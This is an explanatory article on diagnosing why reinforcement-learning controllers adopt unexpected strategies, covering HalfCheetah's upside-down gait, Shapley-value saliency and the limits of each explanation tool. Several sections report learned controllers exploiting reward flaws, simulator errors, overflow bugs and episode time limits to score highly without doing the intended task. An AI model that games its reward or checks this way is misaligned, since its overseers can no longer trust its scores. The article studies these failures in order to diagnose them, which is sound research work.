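# Explaining why a learned controller adopted an unusual strategy

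## What would count as explaining a controller's unusual strategy?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a machine, simulated or real, and receives a score for the result, called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the controller to raise its score. The designers choose the scoring rule but leave the movements open, which makes the method attractive but also leads to some odd results. A simulated runner may travel on its back, or a controller may gain speed from an error in the physics simulator. An *unusual strategy* is behaviour that earns a high reward in training but that the designers did not expect.

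Researchers have built several kinds of tool to explain why a learned controller moves as it does, but these tools do not all answer the same question.

### The basic terms

At each time step the controller receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing the machine. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's vocabulary, distinguishes this from the *state*, a complete description of the world; an observation may leave some of it out. One number in the observation, such as a joint angle, is an *observation feature*. The *policy* is the learned function, usually a neural network, that maps the observation to an *action*. In *continuous control* the actions are real numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints. In an Atari game the action is one of a short list of joystick moves. This difference will come up often because researchers did much of the careful testing of explanation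 tools on Atari.

After each action the environment returns a *reward*. For moving machines this is commonly a weighted sum,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t},$$

where each $r_i$ is a *reward term*, such as forward speed or an energy penalty, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much it counts. An *environment feature* is any property of the world outside that sum: how the simulator models contact with the ground, how long a time step lasts, or when an episode (one run from start to reset) ends.

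Training aims at the total of rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. This total is the *discounted return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ that is usually a little below 1. Stanford's *RL Basics*, a set of course notes, gives the rule of thumb that the sum looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 means roughly 100 steps. The cut-off is soft: a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value.

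The last term is the *Q-function*, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$. It is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Many training algorithms learn an estimate of it alongside the policy. When people say that a controller "expects" some reward, they can point to this number. The assumption that the controller follows the same policy afterwards is easy to overlook and causes trouble later.

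### A runner with two legs

HalfCheetah, a standard test for continuous control, is a two-legged runner in the MuJoCo physics simulator. It is confined to a vertical plane, so it can move forward or backward and can tip over, but it cannot fall sideways. Gymnasium's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, lists 17 observation features: the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles, and nine velocities. By default, the observation omits the distance covered so far. The action is six torques, each between −1 and 1, for the thigh, shin and foot of the back and front legs.

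The reward has two terms:

$$r_t = 1 \times \text{forward speed} \;-\; 0.1 \times \lVert a_t \rVert^2,$$

where the second term, the control cost, is a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. MO-Gymnasium, a companion library for rewards with several parts, supplies the two as separate numbers and recovers the standard reward with the weights 1.0 and 0.1.

In HalfCheetah, the control cost is at most 0.6 per step, when all six torques are at full strength. Any forward movement faster than 0.6 metres per second therefore earns more reward than lying still, whatever the runner's posture, because the body's tilt is part of the observation but not the reward. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained a policy that earned an average reward of about 9,668 per 1,000-step episode. That is about 9.7 per step, which implies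 a speed of around 10 metres per second, with the control cost small by comparison.

Falling over does not end the episode either. Gymnasium's page states that HalfCheetah "never terminates"; a run stops after 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for safe training, adds a termination rule for this machine so that falls can be counted. It also attaches a penalty of 1 to the final step and reasonably treats that penalty as immaterial next to returns in the thousands. Ending the episode early has a much larger effect, since a runner earning 9.7 per step that falls at step 100 would lose some 8,700 in future reward. A termination rule can thus act like a large penalty without changing any reward term, and someone who looks for causes only among the reward terms will miss it.

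In the stock version, a fall hurts performance only by slowing the runner. The loss can still be large. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration methods, reports that a cheetah running too fast may fall, and that its performance then drops suddenly.

### Running on the back

Some HalfCheetah policies flip the simulated runner onto its back and keep it there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) shows a video of one such policy moving forward upside down and offers his "best guess" at how training produced it. He suggests that, during early random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward. Then one large burst of force produced a backflip and a little more reward, and the policy learned to repeat it. Once the runner was reliably landing on its back, learning to shuffle along in that position was easier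 than learning to get up and run.

This explanation is plausible, but Irpan calls it a guess. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) provide firmer evidence in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, because they saw the same behaviour in their own runs and found a change that eliminated it. They trained HalfCheetah with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a Q-function and pushes the policy toward actions to which the Q-function gives a higher value. Such an algorithm needs some source of variety to discover better movements. The researchers compared four options: no added noise, independent random noise on the torques, random noise on the torques that drifts smoothly over time, and random noise on the policy network's weights.

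The first three quickly converged on a runner that flips onto its back and "wiggles" forward. The fourth began in much the same way, then abandoned this gait and reached significantly higher returns. One difference is how the noise affects a run. Noise on the torques jolts the runner independently of its state, whereas noise on the weights alters the policy once, at the start of an episode, so the runner tries out one different way of moving for all 1,000 steps.

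The reward and the environment were identical in all four conditions, so the reward did not favour moving on the back over running on the feet. Irpan makes the same distinction. He uses "reward hacking" only for solutions that earn more than the intended one, and classes the upside-down runner as a poor *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves, though a quite different strategy would earn more. He considers poor local optima much more common than reward hacking. An engineer who sees the runner wiggling on its back would therefore be wrong to conclude that lying down earns more reward.

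### Three questions in one

"Why did it do that?" can ask for at least three things here.

1. Which observation features does the action depend on now?
2. Which future rewards does the controller expect from the action?
3. What in the reward, the environment or the training run caused this policy to be learned?

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that someone who asks "Why did you take action A?" may want to know which features produced the action or why the agent didn't choose another one. They treat "What is the agent working to achieve?" as a separate question with its own test. Their examples come from a grid world in which a soldier picks from a handful of discrete actions, but the first question is no less ambiguous when a controller outputs torques.

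For the upside-down runner, an answer to the first question might correctly show that the torque at the back thigh depends mainly on body tilt and shin speed. Yasui and colleagues produced findings of this kind for their HalfCheetah policy, which had learned a stable run. Keeping the policy fixed, they recorded five episodes, sorted the states into ten recurring phases of the stride, and fitted each phase with a simple model in which each observation feature contributes separately to a torque. The same procedure would work on a runner that travels upside down, and the result might be accurate in every phase. It would describe how the wiggle works, but it would not show whether a bad reward, a missing fall rule or an unlucky training run led to it, because the procedure examines only the finished policy.

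The second question seems closer to what people want to know, but its answer can mislead them. HalfCheetah's reward has only two terms, one of them tiny, so the expected reward comes almost entirely from forward speed. That is true whether the runner is on its back or its feet, so the answer can't explain why the controller uses one position rather than the other. Comparing actions can mislead people even more. The Q-function values the torques that would begin to roll the upside-down runner onto its feet by assuming that the same policy takes over again 0.05 seconds later. This policy has only ever practised wiggling and would probably waste the roll, so the action correctly gets a low value for this policy. Someone who took that value as a measure of the reward itself would conclude that standing up doesn't increase returns, but the higher returns in the experiment by Plappert and colleagues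 contradict this.

The third answer is that training produced the gait on the back when noise was added to the torques, but not when it was added to the weights. This is the best-supported causal statement available about the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which joint angle the thigh torque follows at any given moment. An engineer therefore couldn't use it to predict whether a faulty tilt sensor would upset the gait.

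The third question also has more than one true answer. The choice of noise made a difference. The lack of a posture term and the lack of a fall rule presumably did too, in that adding either might have prevented the behaviour. Plappert and colleagues varied only the noise, so their comparison cannot settle that. Asking for *the* cause is therefore a little misleading. A usable answer identifies a reward term or environment feature that made the strategy appear, or appear more often, compared with a stated alternative.

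The words "more frequent" are needed because the same setup can yield different strategies with different *seeds*. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, which fixes such things as the network's initial weights and the sequence of random noise. Irpan trained ten controllers on a very simple continuous-control task, balancing a pendulum with a single torque, and changed only the seed. Seven runs worked and three failed. Seeds can also produce different behaviour with similar scores. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), five seeds of a simulated human sprinter all covered between 98 and 101 metres in ten seconds with nearly the same leg motion, but the arms moved differently, and two of the five occasionally swung them in a pronounced way. An investigator with only one of those two sprinters could easily invent an explanation for the arm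 swing based on the reward, but the other seeds are evidence against it.

So one trained controller is weak evidence about what its setup tends to produce, however closely someone inspects it. Answering the third question requires several training runs with the suspected cause present and several with it changed.

### Which tool answers which question

Surveys of this field group its methods differently. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed over 250 papers, found no agreed scheme, and grouped methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use categories closer to the three questions: one for the features behind an action, one for long-term behaviour, and one for the learning process together with the components of the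 task. The last category includes both methods that split up the expected reward, which answer question 2, and methods that trace behaviour to training data, which bear on question 3. These need to be kept separate for the upside-down runner. Methods that trace behaviour to training data are also rare, with two papers listed in the survey's table of representative work.

| Tool | What the investigator does | Question |
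|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Scores how strongly each observation feature affects the policy's output in a given state | 1 |
| Distillation | Trains a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree or a formula, to imitate the policy | 1 |
| Counterfactual rollout | Runs the same policy again with one thing changed: the state, an action or the environment | 1, and a check on 2 |
| Reward decomposition | Learns or estimates a separate Q-function for each reward term | 2 |
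| Retraining test | Trains new controllers with one reward term or environment feature changed | 3 |

In the entry for counterfactual rollouts, a *rollout* is one run of the policy from a chosen starting state. If the investigator tilts the body at the start and the gait collapses, the result helps answer question 1. The investigator can also force a different action and add up the rewards that follow to check the Q-function's prediction. Changing the friction of the ground shows whether the finished policy relies on it. Only new training runs can test whether the friction is why the policy came about, because the policy was already complete when the friction changed.

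Distillation adds a difficulty because people read a copy of the policy. Milani and colleagues point out that even when the copy performs well, the explanation is still the approximate model and not the original policy. *Fidelity* measures how closely the two match, and it can be measured in two ways. The first compares the copy's six torques with the policy's when both are given the same 17 numbers from a recorded state. The second lets the copy control the machine and compares the resulting behaviour. A copy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since small errors in torque move the runner into postures that were not in the recordings and that the copy was not trained to handle. For an upside-down runner, the second measure requires at least that the runner also end up on its back when the copy controls it.

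## What has turned out to cause unusual strategies?

Researchers have traced a fair number of unusual strategies to their causes. Most of the causes fit one of four descriptions:

1. A reward term measures the wrong thing.
2. The reward terms measure the right things but have badly balanced weights.
3. The environment permits something that the real world does not.
4. The learning algorithm settled early on a poor solution.

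*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of the best-known cases. Its cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate controllers (and sometimes bodies), score each one, and build the next generation from altered copies of the best. The scoring rule, called the *fitness function*, has the same role as the return in reinforcement learning, and flaws in the score or the simulator cause much the same problems in both.

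### The score measures the wrong thing

Petr Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as they could. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot upward, so the block that had started lowest ended up high in the air. The physics was sound, and a real pole with a heavy top could do the same.

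Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe a similar problem in continuous control in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated arm, controlled through nine joint velocities, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movement almost never stacks a brick, so they added partial rewards. The published version gives 0.125 for bringing the fingertips to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it. While they were designing these rewards, one controller learned to flip the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Tipping the brick presumably raised that point far enough to count as a lift. They support the reference-point explanation with a video, not an experiment, but anyone with the code can check the reference point directly.

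In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas evolved drivers for a simulated radio-controlled car with nine on/off commands rather than continuous controls. The track ran around a central box. Fitness counted how many of five aim points the car reached in the right order within 500 time steps, plus its progress towards the next one. One type of controller was a neural network that received the car's position, velocity and orientation. The fittest of these drove into the central box, where it got close enough to the aim points on the left side to raise its fitness without going around the box's left wall. Togelius and Lucas found the glitch by comparing the car's path with the scoring rule.

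The glitch is only part of the explanation. That controller's fitness was a little over 6, while controllers with simulated wall and aim-point sensors averaged 13.59 under the same flawed score by driving proper laps. Most runs with the position-based network reached only about 3, which suggests that evolution had great trouble finding good driving with those inputs. Repairing the score would have removed the trick, but it might well have left a car stuck against a wall.

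### The terms are badly balanced

The stacking arm also failed in another way. One controller held the brick and never stacked it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Each reward term measured what it should, but together they made it risky to move on to the next stage of the task.

The published rewards show how this can happen. Suppose that $n$ steps remain, that a stacking attempt earns nothing for its first $k$ steps, and that it succeeds with probability $p$. Ignoring discounting, second attempts and the small reward for reaching, the controller compares

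$$\underbrace{0.25\,n}_{\text{keep holding}} \quad\text{with}\quad \underbrace{p\,(n-k)}_{\text{try to stack}}.$$

With $n=100$ and $k=10$, trying to stack is better only if $p$ is above about 0.28. A skilled controller should stack, but one that still drops most bricks does better by holding on, so it gets little practice at stacking.

In experiments by Popov and colleagues, controllers that received rewards only for reaching, grasping and stacking did not progress beyond grasping. They learned the full task once the researchers added terms that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. Even without these terms, some controllers learned to stack with rewards only for grasping and stacking when some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper. So the same failure can occur both because the weights were wrong and because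 training rarely reached the useful states.

Designers of legged robots have many chances to make such mistakes. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review of the field, notes that reinforcement learning often needs extensive reward shaping, meaning extra reward terms that guide the learner, before it produces any locomotion.

### The environment permits something unreal

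In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved block creatures that swam by applying torques at their joints. Some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which calculates motion in short steps of length $h$ and treats the velocity and acceleration as constant within each step:

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t.$$

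This is accurate enough for slow motion, but for fast motion it can create energy from nothing. A weight swinging on a frictionless spring with angular frequency $\omega$ should have constant energy, but the two equations multiply its energy by $1+(h\omega)^2$ at every step. With $h=0.01$ seconds, a weight swinging at 2 radians per second gains 0.04% per step, and one swinging at 20 radians per second gains 4%. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but this shows why rapid twitches could succeed where slow strokes did not. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way.

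Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that adjusted its time step automatically to save computation. It used shorter steps for robots with more cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which lengthened the step so much that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time-step calculation. It isn't clear which of these changes was essential, but the code and the video clearly show how a small body gained free energy from the simulator.

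Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, made HalfCheetah move much faster than the runners described earlier. They automatically tuned the settings of PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of how the machine moves and uses it to plan actions. Some of the tuned learners discovered a gait in which the cheetah cartwheels continually. The best five in one search averaged a reward of around 50,000 per 1,000-step episode, which implies a speed near 50 metres per second. Some went so fast that the MuJoCo simulator failed with an overflow error, because a number had grown too large to store.

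The overflow is a simulator failure. The cartwheel is harder to classify, because HalfCheetah has no rule against tipping over and rolling achieved the goal of forward speed. Replaying the same gait with a shorter time step would show how much of the speed comes from numerical error.

Time limits can produce odd behaviour without any error in the physics. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained controllers for Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo machine, with rewards for moving forward and staying upright. Each episode lasted at most 300 steps. Controllers that could observe the time remaining learned to make Hopper hop along and then dive forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". A fall normally loses all later rewards, but at step 300 no later rewards remain. Controllers that could not observe the time remaining did not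 learn the dive. The researchers trained both versions with the same ten seeds, so this is much better evidence than a single odd run.

Is the dive a fault? In a race of 300 steps it is the correct strategy. If the machine is meant to keep hopping, the training algorithm has mistaken a convenience of training for the end of the world. The remedy concerns the target from which the algorithm learns the value of a state:

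$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a real ending, such as a fall,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated return from the next state. With this rule, controllers that trained on episodes of only 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. These are neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the robot's next state. The researchers trained walking policies inside several such networks, then tested the policies in a separate physics model of the robot. Every network they had trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. The only policies that walked came from the network its developers had already released, its two lightest compressed copies,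 and copies that the researchers had trained further, very briefly, on data from the physics model. One possible explanation is that the recordings contained few falls. In that case, the networks could not have learned to predict falls, and the policies would have practised in simulations where the robot hardly ever fell.

The researchers had required in advance that the original, published policy walk in their physics model, which rules out that walking there was impossible, though the model is still not the real robot. Adding falls to the recordings and repeating the training would test whether missing falls were the cause. Prediction error, the usual check on a learned simulator, was also a poor guide to policy quality. In the larger comparison, error one and eight steps ahead ranked the simulators partly in reverse. Even with nineteen simulators, the planned tests did not settle whether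 any check predicts policy quality.

### The learning algorithm settled too early

The reward alone does not explain why the HalfCheetah wiggles along on its back, since a different kind of exploration noise led to a better gait under the same reward. Pardo and colleagues found another example in Hopper. With a discount factor of 1 and without the remaining time in its observation, the controller actively stayed in place and collected the bonus for staying upright. The size of the bonus was not enough to cause this, because controllers that observed the remaining time moved forward with the same bonus and discount factor.

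Without a clock, the algorithm could not learn accurate values. A state with 200 steps left is worth far more than the same posture with 2 steps left, but the two look identical without the time, so training averages their values. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, Pardo and colleagues plotted the learned values and found that the estimate fell steadily as time ran out when the algorithm had a clock, but stayed flat when it didn't.

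*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the length of the time limit affects how often an untrained policy happens to reach the goal, and that this frequency correlates with final performance.

The cartwheeling cheetah is the opposite case, because its unusual strategy earned more than the expected one. One of the tuning methods tested by Zhang and colleagues returned a learner to an earlier checkpoint whenever its performance dropped sharply. Cheetahs trained this way reliably learned to run fast but did not learn to roll. The researchers suggest that a cheetah must stumble and fall before it can discover rolling, and that the method kept undoing the falls. This is plausible, but when they tuned the planner's settings, most learners found by plain random search also finished near 10,000, without any backtracking. Backtracking may therefore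 be enough to prevent rolling, but a cheetah trained without it won't necessarily learn to roll.

A strategy that is easy to find can also work well. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physical two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and some reached it by spinning in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible controller settings produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the wheels. Spinning also worked better at high speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

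### Telling the causes apart

A good first step is to score the intended behaviour under the existing reward, using another training run or a hand-written controller. If the intended behaviour scores higher than the unusual strategy, the learning algorithm failed to learn it. If it scores lower, the reward or the environment favours the unusual strategy, and the engineer can look for the signs below.

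| Cause | What an observer sees | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A term measures the wrong thing | The score is high but the task remains undone, even in accurate physics | Recalculate the term by hand for a few recorded states |
| Badly balanced terms | The controller protects one reward and gives up another; each term is sensible alone | Retrain with different weights |
| An unreal environment | Impossible speed or energy, or behaviour that depends on the time limit | Shorten the time step, change simulator, or extend the episode |
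| A poor early solution | Other seeds or training settings earn more under the same reward | Retrain with different exploration or starting states |

These signs overlap. The racing car exploited a faulty score and also missed a better strategy, so it belongs in two rows. Symptoms on real hardware overlap too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of differences between simulated and real robots, links simplistic contact assumptions to slipping and instability, wrong physical parameters to overshooting, and accumulated integration error to worse performance on long tasks. But it also lists instability as a symptom of wear, so a robot that shakes could be worn or could have been trained with simplistic contact assumptions.

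Changing one thing at a time is more informative. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) investigates false contacts in SAPIEN, a physics library for simulated robot benchmarks. It changes a single constant in the contact calculation, from $2^{-23}$ to $2^{-46}$, and examines 20 false contacts, between pieces that did not intersect, and 4 real ones. The real contacts are needed because a change that removed every contact would also remove the false ones. The fault here was in the simulator, not a learned strategy, but the same method would suit a controller suspected of exploiting contacts.

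### How people found the causes

In these cases people found the cause mainly by watching the machine, reading the code and comparing training runs. They often knew where to look because of a strange score. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were producing forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which the scoring rule treated as a perfectly gentle landing. In another case a simulated robot arm took five times as long as usual to learn to reach its targets. By watching it, people found that its main motor was dead and that it was turning by whipping its elbow around.

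Saliency, distillation and reward decomposition played no reported part in any of these discoveries. This is weak evidence against them, because many of the cases are older than the tools and nobody reports having tried them. Retraining did help make the discoveries in the Hopper and Lego experiments.

Published cases also make finding the cause look easier than it is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. A bug with a funny video and a neat explanation is more likely to be included in such a collection than a strange gait that nobody understood. The sample is also no guide to which cause is most common. Judging from experience rather than a count, Lehman and colleagues think a badly specified score is probably the most frequent source of surprise in digital evolution, whereas Irpan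 considers poor local optima much more common than reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

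## Which observations is the controller responding to?

For HalfCheetah, a saliency method produces 102 scores at every time step, one for the effect of each of the 17 observation features on each of the six torques. These methods don't require retraining the controller, so they are easy to try on an unusual strategy. The scores are harder to interpret, because different methods can disagree about the same policy in the same state and each can be correct by its own definition.

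### Gradients, perturbations and Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient of torque $a_j$ with respect to observation feature $o_i$,

$$g_{ji}=\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial o_i},$$

which measures how fast the torque changes when that feature changes slightly and the other 16 stay the same. Neural network software calculates gradients routinely, so all 102 cost almost nothing. They do need some care with units, because a joint angle in radians and a speed in metres per second vary over different ranges. Multiplying each gradient by the usual spread of its feature makes them roughly comparable.

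A gradient can also be close to zero when the action depends strongly on an observation. Many policies squash their output to keep the torque between −1 and 1. Suppose a torque depends only on the body's tilt $\theta$, with $a=\tanh(5\theta)$. At a tilt of 1 radian, the torque is 0.9999. Because this is almost at the limit, the gradient is only about 0.0009, and tilt gets a score near zero.

A perturbation score avoids this by making a larger change. The engineer replaces one feature with another value and records how much the torque changes. Changing the tilt from 1 to 0 lowers the torque from almost 1 to 0. For Atari images, researchers blur part of the screen or paint over an object with the background colour. Blurring doesn't work on a single number like a joint angle, so the engineer must choose a replacement value, such as the average reading or a reading from another moment.

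Changing one reading at a time fails when one reading can substitute for another. Suppose the torque equals the larger of two readings, and both are 0.8. Replacing either one with 0 leaves the torque at 0.8, so both get a score of zero.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with this by trying every combination. They treat the features as players who join a team in random order, and credit each player with the average change it makes on joining. In Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the formula is

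$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a group of features without feature $i$, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. With two features it reduces to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

In the example with the larger of two readings, let 0 stand in for an unknown reading. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$ and the other three values are 0.8, so

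$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.8)=0.4,$$

and $\phi_2$ is also 0.4. The two scores add up to the full 0.8.

Shapley values are provably the only scores that satisfy four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none known. Features that make equal contributions get equal scores, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. If a policy is a weighted average of two others, its scores are the same weighted average of theirs. The theorem takes $v$ as given, so an engineer still has to decide what the policy would do with a reading missing, and two reasonable decisions can produce quite different scores.

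### Behaviour, performance and predictions

Several research groups had already applied SHAP, a Python package for Shapley values, to policies and value functions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that these uses were incorrect or incomplete, partly because it was unclear what the scores explained. The 2025 framework separates three things the scores could explain. *Behaviour* is the action. *Performance*, which the 2025 paper calls the outcome, is the return the policy earns. A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, which may come from the controller's own value function.

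Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and at the second it points left and shows 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for reaching the destination. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second would take the car off the map.

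With neither reading known, the best guess is that the car turns right half the time. Either reading alone is enough to know that it turns right at the first junction, so each gets 0.25 for that turn. For performance, the car must drive with the readings missing at that junction. It earns 8 points whichever way it turns, so both readings get zero. For predictions, the car sees everything, and only the person estimating its return lacks the readings. That person first guesses 8.5, the average for the two junctions, and learning either reading lowers the guess to 8.

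| Score for each of the two readings | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Performance (return earned) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (return estimated) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

These targets are easy to mix up with algorithms such as DDPG, which produce both a policy and a Q-function. In a small grid world from the 2023 paper, the best action is to go north from every square, so knowing the position cannot change the agent's actions or reward. The vertical coordinate still has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the Q-function in the starting row. Similarly, an engineer who ran SHAP on the upside-down runner's Q-function could find a large score for body height and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the policy uses height to choose actions.

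The road signs and the grid world involve discrete actions. For continuous control, the 2025 framework considers policies that draw each action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and it explains the mean action $\mu(s)$. The value of a group of known features is

$$v_s(C)=\mathbb E\bigl[\mu(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr],$$

the average of the mean action over states that share those known readings, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other guess from the known readings has a smaller expected squared error. They give no worked example for this case, because it would require an estimate of how often the policy visits each part of a continuous state space.

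They also leave the details of continuous performance scores to later work. One difficulty is that the definition removes readings only in the state under examination, and a running machine almost never returns to exactly the same state. For HalfCheetah, this would mean hiding the tilt for a single 0.05-second step, which would usually make little difference to a 50-second run even if the gait depended heavily on tilt throughout.

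### When pitch and height move together

The readings of a running machine rarely vary independently. Suppose that a learned gait makes the front of the body pitch up whenever the body rises, in perfect step. Let $p$ be the pitch and $h$ the height, each measured from its average in units of its usual spread, so that $p=h$ at every moment of the gait. Now compare three policies for one torque:

$$a_A=0.2\,p,\qquad a_B=0.2\,h,\qquad a_C=0.8\,p-0.6\,h.$$

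All three give $0.2\,p$ along the gait, so we cannot use recordings of normal running to distinguish them. For example, the torque is 0.2 at the moment when $p=h=1$.

One way to fill in a missing reading, called *conditional* masking, is to use states from the gait that match the known reading. The formula for $v_s(C)$ does this. A pitch of 1 implies a height of 1, so either reading alone gives a torque of 0.2, and each gets a score of 0.1. The result is the same for all three policies.

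The other common way, *marginal* masking, draws the missing reading from the whole recording and ignores the known one. The missing reading then averages zero. Policy A gives pitch all the credit, and policy B gives it all to height. For policy C, knowing only the pitch gives a torque of 0.8 and knowing only the height gives −0.6, so

$$\phi_p=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(0.2-(-0.6)\bigr)=0.8,\qquad \phi_h=\tfrac12(-0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.2-0.8)=-0.6.$$

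| Policy | Conditional: pitch, height | Marginal: pitch, height |
|---|---|---|
| A: $0.2\,p$ | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0 |
| B: $0.2\,h$ | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.2 |
| C: $0.8\,p-0.6\,h$ | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.6 |

Marginal masking has the advantage of separating policy A from policy B, but it can be misleading about policy C. An engineer who saw scores of 0.8 and −0.6 would probably conclude that the controller balances pitch against height as it runs. But $a_C$ equals $0.2\,p+0.6\,(p-h)$, and the second term is zero throughout the gait. If training contained only such states, the reward did not constrain that term, which could have been left over from the network's random initial weights. The gradient is misleading in the same way, since it also measures the effect of changing pitch while height stays fixed.

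Marginal masking can even create physically impossible poses. Combining a steep downward pitch from one moment with a low height from another could put the runner's head below the ground. The network would still output a torque for this input, but it was never trained on it.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional masking for this reason. They also report an argument for marginal masking, that it always gives a score of zero to a feature the policy never uses. Conditional masking breaks that rule here by giving height a score of 0.1 under policy A. They reply that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so the guarantee seldom matters in practice.

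Marginal masking is relevant to an engineer worried about a sensor fault, because a broken height sensor would produce readings that disagree with the pitch. Conditional masking suits an engineer who wants to know what information is enough to predict the torque during the gait, which is either pitch or height. To find out which one the policy uses, the engineer needs a real situation in which pitch and height no longer vary together, such as a raised patch of ground. Pong has the same ambiguity because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

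A reading that hardly changes causes a different problem, because Shapley values explain how the current action differs from the average action. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional masking, any feature's behaviour scores average exactly zero over the states the policy visits. Their proof concerns discrete actions, but the same argument works for mean torques. So the scores can help explain why the thigh pushes harder now than it did a moment ago, but not behaviour that stays the same for the whole run.

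The runner's tilt is one such constant, because it stays near half a turn once the runner has flipped onto its back. If the replacement values come from recordings made after the flip, tilt will get a score near zero, even if the gait would collapse with an upright reading. Taking the values from an upright runner instead would expose that dependence, but it would also give the policy combinations of readings that it may never have encountered.

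### The cost of exact scores

With 17 features there are $2^{17}=131{,}072$ possible groups of known readings, and each needs an average over all the states the policy visits. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) gives the total for each explanation as $2^{|F|}$ times the number of states, where $|F|$ is the number of features. It proposes a faster method, FastSVERL, which uses two extra neural networks.

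For behaviour, the first network receives a state with some readings blanked out and learns to predict the probability that the policy assigned to an action when it saw the full state. Many full states look the same once some readings are missing. The network cannot match all of them, and training on squared error pushes it towards their average, which is the required $v_s(C)$. The second network outputs the scores of all the features at once, and training reduces the error

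$$\Bigl|\,v_s(C)-v_s(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\,\Bigr|^2$$

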